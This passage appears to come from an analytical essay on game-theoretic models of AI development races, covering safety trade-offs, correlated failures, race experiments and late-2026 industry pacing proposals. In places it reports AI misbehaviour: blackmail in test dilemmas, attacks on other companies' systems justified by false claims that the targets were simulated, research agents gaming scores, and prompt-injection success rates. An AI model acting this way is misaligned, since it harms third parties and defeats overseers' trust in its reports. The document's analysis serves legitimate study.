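The trade-off in these models is usually a smooth curve, based either on the assumption that danger rises steadily with performance or on a power law for safety data, as in Tsoy's model. Some evidence fits a smooth curve. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, nearly tripling the test-like data cut misbehaviour from about 3 to 1 percent, roughly in proportion to the extra data. But two data points are too few to establish a law, and Chen and colleagues found that larger training sets did not improve their results.

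The kind of data can matter far more than the amount. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice dataset to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19 percent of cases instead of 1 percent. Switching from test-like dilemmas to advice also cut the data needed by a factor of 28. Improvements this large change the relationship between the amount of data and the model's behavior, so fitting one curve through all the results would hide them.

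The steepness of the curve affects the prediction even in the simplest contest. If danger in the two-firm example rises with performance to the power $k$, so that a win ends in disaster with probability $(p/A)^k$, the equilibrium risk is

$$\frac{1}{1+2k}$$

That is 50 percent at $k = 0.5$, 33 percent at $k = 1$ and 20 percent at $k = 2$. $A$ still doesn't appear, so better safety methods don't change the risk in any of the three cases. But the risk depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, so a modeller who assumes $k = 1$ for convenience has largely determined how risky the industry will look. When danger rises steeply, the firms stop at a lower risk because each further gain in performance adds much more danger.

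The curve can also break when AI systems start doing a new kind of work. Kutasov and colleagues explain that Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chat. That had been enough while people mostly used models for conversation, but it was no longer enough once models acted as agents that use software tools, so the same methods suddenly gave less safety.

The risk depends heavily on whether firms anticipate such a break. Suppose $A$ is 6 up to a performance of 1 and 3 above it. If both firms know this, they stop at 1, where the risk is 17 percent, because going even slightly further would double it. The known break therefore acts like a performance cap. If both believe $A$ is 6 everywhere, they choose a performance of 2, and the true risk is 67 percent, much higher than they intended.

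The amount of performance lost to a safety method can change within months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 uses classifiers, separate programs that block requests for high-risk work such as writing attack software. Help Net Security reports that in early testing they blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1's classifiers, with about 60 percent fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are equally robust. Each blocked harmless request is a loss of performance, so this loss has probably fallen, but by how much is unclear because the count also includes requests that the classifiers were right to block.

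Progress can also reverse. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report that it adjusted how readily its new models refuse high-risk requests after they became less resistant to jailbreaks. A game-theoretic model calibrated on one release may therefore be wrong about the next. A firm that expects a method to become much cheaper soon also has a reason to postpone safety spending, which a model with a fixed curve leaves out.

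### Competing systems share flaws

Many models in which any firm can cause a disaster calculate the chance of avoiding one by multiplying together each firm's probability of staying safe. This is correct only if the firms' systems fail independently, and there are good reasons to expect shared failures.

Developers train their systems partly on the same public text. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude's blackmail came largely from stories about badly behaved AI in that text. When they gave the AI in one of the dilemmas a name other than Claude, the model misbehaved more often. Training on new stories about well-behaved AI reduced the misbehaviour. If the explanation is right, other developers' models have probably learned to misbehave from the same stories.

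Different firms' models do fail in similar ways. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially marked in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other companies.

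Attack success rates still differ widely between models. Gray Swan found that hidden instructions in a prompt changed the behaviour of Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3 percent of attacks, compared with 94.3 percent for a model from Nvidia. Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. The systems therefore seem to share types of flaw but differ in how vulnerable they are to them.

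Total risk depends on whether systems fail on the same occasion, which average failure rates don't measure. For example, two systems that are each 80 percent safe could fail on the same occasions or on different ones.

| How failures are linked | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 4% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 28% | 12% |
| Always together | 20% | 20% |

If a single failure is enough for a disaster, assuming that failures are independent overstates the risk. But sometimes society can cope with one failure by switching to another system, as a hospital could if only one of its two suppliers had a fault. In that case, the assumption understates the risk, by up to a factor of five in this example.

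Shared flaws can also make firms launch earlier, as in Choi and colleagues' model. In Polborn's comparison, however, each player chooses the same safety level whether failures are independent or shared, and only the total risk changes. If the whole industry shares a flaw, a published fix helps every firm, so each firm has more reason to wait for another to pay for the research.

Automated research could make safety methods more alike. Chen and colleagues had teams of AI agents look for ways to reduce misbehaviour, and the agents mostly converged on one kind of method for each problem. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. All the agents used the same Claude model and read the same literature, so agents from competing firms might differ more. If they also converge, one overlooked weakness could end up in many products.

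### Safety can change after release

In most of the models, $A$ or $s$ is fixed once a firm finishes its safety work. But customers often train a system further for their own purposes. The travel agencies in Tsoy's model do this, and their training only makes the product safer.

Safety training can survive further training in favourable conditions. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but those rewards were for harmless behaviour. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive long training on unrelated tasks, which is closer to what a customer would do.

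Chen and colleagues needed only about 30 minutes of training on one chip to significantly reduce misbehaviour in small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They could do this because the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, were available to download. They wanted to make the models safer, but the next person to train a model may want something else.

A firm that keeps its weights private has more control over how its model is used. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5.2 has looser ones for approved customers. Much of the difference in misuse risk therefore comes from screening and access rules outside the trained model. A firm that publishes its weights can neither impose those rules on people who run their own copies nor recall the copies. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm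 withdraws a system once it proves unsafe, so their model fits private weights much better than open ones.

Safety methods that others can remove may raise total risk in the two-firm example. Suppose better safety training raises $A$ from 3 to 6, and both firms respond by raising performance from 1 to 2. The risk from the original systems stays at 33 percent. But copies that have lost the new training still have an $A$ of 3, so their risk rises from 33 to 67 percent. If one copy in ten has lost the training, the average risk rises to 37 percent. This assumes that the firms ignore harm from altered copies. A firm that had to pay for that harm would raise its performance by less.

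### AI is changing the cost of safety research

Gan and Tan assume that safety research produces knowledge at a constant rate, and the two-firm example has a constant cost $c$. Both assumptions are doubtful now that AI systems can do some of the research.

In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten alignment failures. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

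The comparison favours the agents because the humans, who had up to eight hours each, could not test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents still cost much less. Five agents at $4 an hour each cost about $130 for 6.4 hours, compared with $1,200 for a researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours. These figures leave out the cost of the chips and of the agents' initial reading.

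In another trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours designing training data to help align a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent in an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training. The winning dataset had only about 2,400 examples.

These gains are largest where researchers can measure success quickly. The agents had clear scores to improve, and each attempt took half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after days of work by an AI agent, and others have no test. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning a method to get a lucky score. None of these attempts produced a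 winning method, but a modeller who equates higher scores with more safety knowledge would have to assume that monitoring always catches such cheating.

AI is speeding up capability research too. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluation organization METR estimates that AI makes AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. A model in which AI speeds up only safety research will be too optimistic.

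Pacing may not last even if AI speeds up the firms and the safety threshold equally. In the invented values used earlier for Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is possible when the threshold rises at 0.8 of the firms' top speed. If both become 1.9 times as fast while the hazard per month stays the same, the payoff from pacing becomes 0.68 and the payoff from racing 0.71, so pacing no longer lasts. The gap between the two speeds nearly doubles even though their ratio stays the same, so the extra growth that firms get from racing nearly doubles too. For pacing to remain possible, the threshold would have to rise at least twice as fast as before. This is an inference from the model's formulas, and it would change if faster research also altered the monthly hazard.

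When AI makes safety research cheaper, the effect on safety depends on which failures the research can fix. If AI mainly helps fix failures that are easy to measure, firms may speed up in response while the harder problems stay unsolved.

### A checklist for a published model

1. **What does the firm choose?** If it picks a safety level directly, ask how far the result would change if training could miss that level.
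2. **Can the firm be wrong about its own safety?** Look for separate symbols for believed and actual risk. If there is only one, recalculate with firms that think they are twice as safe as they are.
3. **Which risk and which kind of performance does the model describe?** A result about chatbot errors may not apply to blackmail or weapons.
4. **What shape does the trade-off have?** Make danger rise more steeply, then add a break that the firms don't know about.
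5. **How does the model combine the firms' risks?** Compare independent failures with identical ones, and check whether one failure is enough for a disaster.
6. **Who can change the system after release?** Check whether the firm can withdraw it and whether it pays for harm from altered copies.
7. **What does AI do to research speed?** Speed up safety and capability research separately, then together.
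8. **Does the paper report safety spending and risk separately?** If it reports only spending, it can't show whether anyone is safer.

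## Compare the predictions with what firms and test subjects do

Each kind of model predicts how firms will react when safety methods improve, whether they will publish their own methods, and what they will do if a rival slows down. Outsiders can observe some of this behavior. The first three rows of the table come from the two-firm example. The last row is an inference from Fudenberg and Koh's model.

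| Kind of model | When a better safety method appears | The firm's own safety methods | When a rival halves its performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One race, no performance cap | Firms speed up and risk stays the same | Kept secret | The firm slows down by 18% |
| One race, cap of 2, $A = 12$ | Speed stays the same and risk falls | Free to publish | The firm doesn't slow down |
| Market with buyers who value safety ($\gamma = 3$), no cap | Firms speed up and risk stays the same | Kept secret, though good test results help sales | The firm slows down by 7% |
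| Repeated race with pacing | Firms speed up along with the safety threshold | Worth publishing | A leader eventually waits |

A firm loses by publishing its method only if its rival can use it to go faster. Without a cap, a firm with $A = 6$ facing a rival with $A = 3$ expects 0.43 of the prize. If it publishes its method, the rival speeds up and the firm expects only 0.33. A rival at the cap can't speed up, so the firm loses nothing by publishing.

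Safety spending is much less informative, because it can rise by similar amounts whether the risk goes up or down. When firms pay for their own research and keep the findings, total spending starts at 33 percent of the prize. If a third firm joins, the risk rises and spending goes up to 40 percent. If buyers start to care about safety ($\gamma = 1$), the risk falls, but spending still goes up to 38 percent.

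Real budgets would help calibrate the models, but the models don't use them. Gan's model assumes a 5 percent safety share rather than taking the figure from a laboratory's accounts. Budgets would also leave out some of what developers give up for safety, such as the time a developer loses to its rivals when it pauses training for a month.

### People in an AI race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and neither player knew when it would end.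 The company in front at the end won 100 units, and tied companies split the prize.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before running the study that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no difference. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

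The payoffs may explain why the maximum mattered so little. In a nine-round race between two players who always choose Safe, each earns 59 units. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and expects 99 units at the 90 percent maximum and 103 at the 60 percent maximum. The higher maximum therefore reduces the expected gain from one unsafe choice by only 4 units, from 44 to 40.

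Lowering the maximum also resembles a safety breakthrough from outside the race, because it makes every unsafe choice less dangerous. If people choose Unsafe half the time under both maximums, there is no risk compensation, and a winner's chance of a setback falls from 45 to 30 percent. The null result is some evidence against the full offset in the two-firm example, but it doesn't rule out a small reaction. Players chose Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, but the difference was not significant in their analysis of rounds after the first.

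The main positive findings come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This is the study's most robust result. It fits both a single race, in which a faster rival makes speed more attractive, and a repeated race, in which players punish each other.

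The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. This result was only just significant ($p = 0.048$), and not significant when players' first choices were left out ($p = 0.113$). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

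Players may also choose Unsafe for reasons other than fear of falling behind. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, so one who is certain to lose can choose Unsafe for the higher payment without any risk. In the AI models, a player who is behind is usually still at risk, because a disaster caused by the leader harms it too.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

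Claude Opus 5 and people had similar averages but behaved differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven while Claude Opus 5 used only two. Claude Opus 5 also reacted far more sharply to the maximum risk than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when it was low and almost never when it was high.

They also calculated what players would do if successful strategies spread through a population, using the model that Fernández Domingos and Han had built for their experiment. At its main setting, the model predicts 98 percent Unsafe play at the 60 percent maximum and 2 percent at the 90 percent maximum, but people's play did not differ between the two. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit their data better only by assuming that payoffs have very little influence on which strategies spread.

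A language model's choices depend heavily on its instructions. Pham and colleagues varied how willing to take risks the company's executive was in the description they gave to models. The boldest description raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points over the most cautious one, depending on the model. A company that used a language model to simulate its competitors could therefore get very different answers by changing one sentence.

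The models may not have understood the game, either. In a separate check, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues didn't report this check for the seven models in the main comparison, some of which are much more capable. As with the safety tests discussed earlier, we can't tell why a system made a choice just because the choice is plausible.

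Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent. These figures don't show whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, because the payments and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players.

None of these players could improve safety technology, so the experiments can test how people react to a rival's speed, but not whether a firm would pay for safety research, keep it secret or share it. An older family of race games has the same limitation. In one, from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), a player that follows safety rules pays a fixed cost and moves at normal speed, while a player that ignores them moves faster by a fixed factor. Cimpeanu and colleagues found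 that unsafe behaviour becomes less common when a few players have many more connections than the rest, but no player can make fast development less dangerous.

In the experiment, a setback hurts only the player who suffers it, so nobody has to worry about a rival's carelessness. This omission also matters for predicted risk, because in most AI models that worry is what makes mutual restraint attractive.

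### A measured race in structural biology

Biologists who work out the shapes of proteins compete to publish first, and a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, records how long they took and how good the result was. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this archive to measure how competition affects quality. They defined each protein structure's potential as the number of citations they predicted it would attract, based on facts that scientists knew before starting.

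They compared structures at the 90th percentile of this scale with structures at the 10th. High-potential structures were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished these structures more than two months faster, and the structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. The quality scores measure things like how fine a detail the experiment could detect, which better writing can't improve.

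Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins had lower-quality structures because they were harder to study. They looked at publicly funded groups whose task was to cover a wide range of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. Only about 20 percent of these groups' structures appeared in journals, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists' structures. The link between potential and low quality was weaker in the public groups, whereas difficulty alone should have affected both kinds of team equally. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who believed that a project was more competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

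These results support the basic prediction that rivalry makes people trade care for speed. They also suggest that a valuable prize can make a race worse by attracting more competitors. In the two-firm example, doubling the prize doesn't change the firms' choices, because it doubles every payoff. But if the bigger prize attracts a third firm, the risk rises from 33 to 40 percent. In Hill and Stein's model, promising projects similarly attract more scientists, who then rush.

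The comparison with AI is seriously limited because nobody can redo an AI launch after a catastrophe. AI firms therefore have more to lose from rushing and might take more care than the biologists did. In biology, other teams later redid many of the rushed structures, and most of the lost quality eventually came back. The cost was mainly duplicated work, which Hill and Stein estimate at $2.3 to $6.6 billion since 1971, based on $120,000 per repeated structure. Less certain cost figures give a range of $1.5 to $8.8 billion. The study also measures how carefully scientists used their methods, not how much they invested in better ones, so it is good evidence for the models with fixed technology but does not test those with endogenous technology.

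### Promises that depend on rivals

Some AI developers have said in writing that their safeguards may depend on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which describes its safeguards against severe harm. The new version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment.

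The clause fits either a single race or a repeated one, and we can't tell from the wording alone which the company had in mind. In the single race with two firms and $A = 3$, if one firm doubles its performance from 1 to 2, the other's best reply rises from 1 to 1.16. In a repeated race, each firm would stay careful because it expects the other to retaliate.

### Calls to slow down, and two actual delays

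In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier" so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

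Two companies also slowed some of their own work. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to work on safety and security. The company said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Proposes Limits on AI Intelligence to Ensure Human Control*.

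A forum post called *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* offers a model that fits the public calls. Two sides decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. Winning is worth $W$, losing to the other side costs the same amount, and a catastrophe costs both sides $D$. The winner loses control of its AI with probability $q$. If neither side builds, both get zero. A side that builds alone expects $(1-q)W - qD$, which is negative once

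$$q > \frac{W}{W+D}$$

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Above it, each side would rather pause if the other pauses, but would still build if the other builds. Each side then mainly needs to know that the other will pause, so it makes sense for company leaders to announce that they would welcome a joint slowdown. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more.

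A simpler explanation for the delays is that the companies learned their systems were less safe than they had thought, which gives a firm a reason to slow down whatever its rivals do. Before the delays, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their AI agents broke into other companies' systems. In the two-firm example, suppose both firms believe that $A$ is 6 and choose a performance of 2. If one of them discovers that its own $A$ is only 3, it cuts its performance to 1.16 even though its rival stays at 2. Both companies said their delays were for safety and security work, which is consistent with this explanation.

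The delays also don't show that one developer was responding to the other. OpenAI said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. Even if rivals did respond, the effect could be hard to see. In Gan's model, when one of three laboratories cuts capability research from 50 to 10 percent of its compute, the other two cut theirs only to 46 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 68 percent.

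Faster progress doesn't prove that AI developers are racing harder. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the increase to AI systems doing research. A developer could therefore progress faster than before with the same effort, or even slightly less.

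Critics suspect that the calls to slow down have another motive, keeping out competitors. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Established firms would ask for common rules whether they wanted to prevent a disaster or to keep out competitors, so the request is weak evidence for either motive.

### The White House Accord

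On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four layers of control. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses the safeguards, and an independent committee of the board oversees the process. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony without signing.

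The accord fits models in which firms agree on safety effort but stay free to choose their speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, similarly summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden systems, pacing is easier to sustain when a rival's secret progress is discovered quickly. Outside auditors could speed up that discovery, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results. An auditor that reports only to the company's own board doesn't help rivals find out sooner.

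### The exchange over capability limits

OpenAI went further and proposed limits on capability itself. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal figures on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on a logarithmic version of the scale, and that a model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level that none will pass until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

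On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended this into a series of limits that would rise as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that they cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards. The racing models suggest that a firm would call for such standards if it wanted to slow down but gained little by doing so alone.

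Such a limit would also change the incentive to fund safety research. Suppose each firm in the two-firm example pays for its own research, keeps the findings and may raise its performance only while its risk stays at or below 10 percent. Safety research then becomes the only way to go faster. Total spending on it rises from 33 to 45 percent of the prize, the risk falls from 33 to 10 percent, and each firm's expected payoff after research costs rises from 0.167 to 0.225. Here risk falls as safety spending rises because the rule prevents firms from using the whole improvement to speed up. The result holds only if somebody can measure the risk and enforce the rule.

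Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's plan doesn't specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from tests on the company's internal code. On the same day, Amodei proposed a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. It would also require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. His proposal is closer than OpenAI's to the binding common rule in Gan's model, although it would not set each laboratory's research share.

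Publishing the figures could help developers reassure one another, but it could also discourage rivals, as when firms reveal their technology in Jansen's model. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Comparable figures from other laboratories were not available at the time, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick for capability. A firm in a repeated race might disclose first in the hope that its rivals will too, but publishing figures does not itself slow development.

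Pachocki admitted, as Diario TI reports, that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. As thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure in OpenAI's own data although they came out almost three years apart, so most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress, and firms could have kept racing without reaching the limit.
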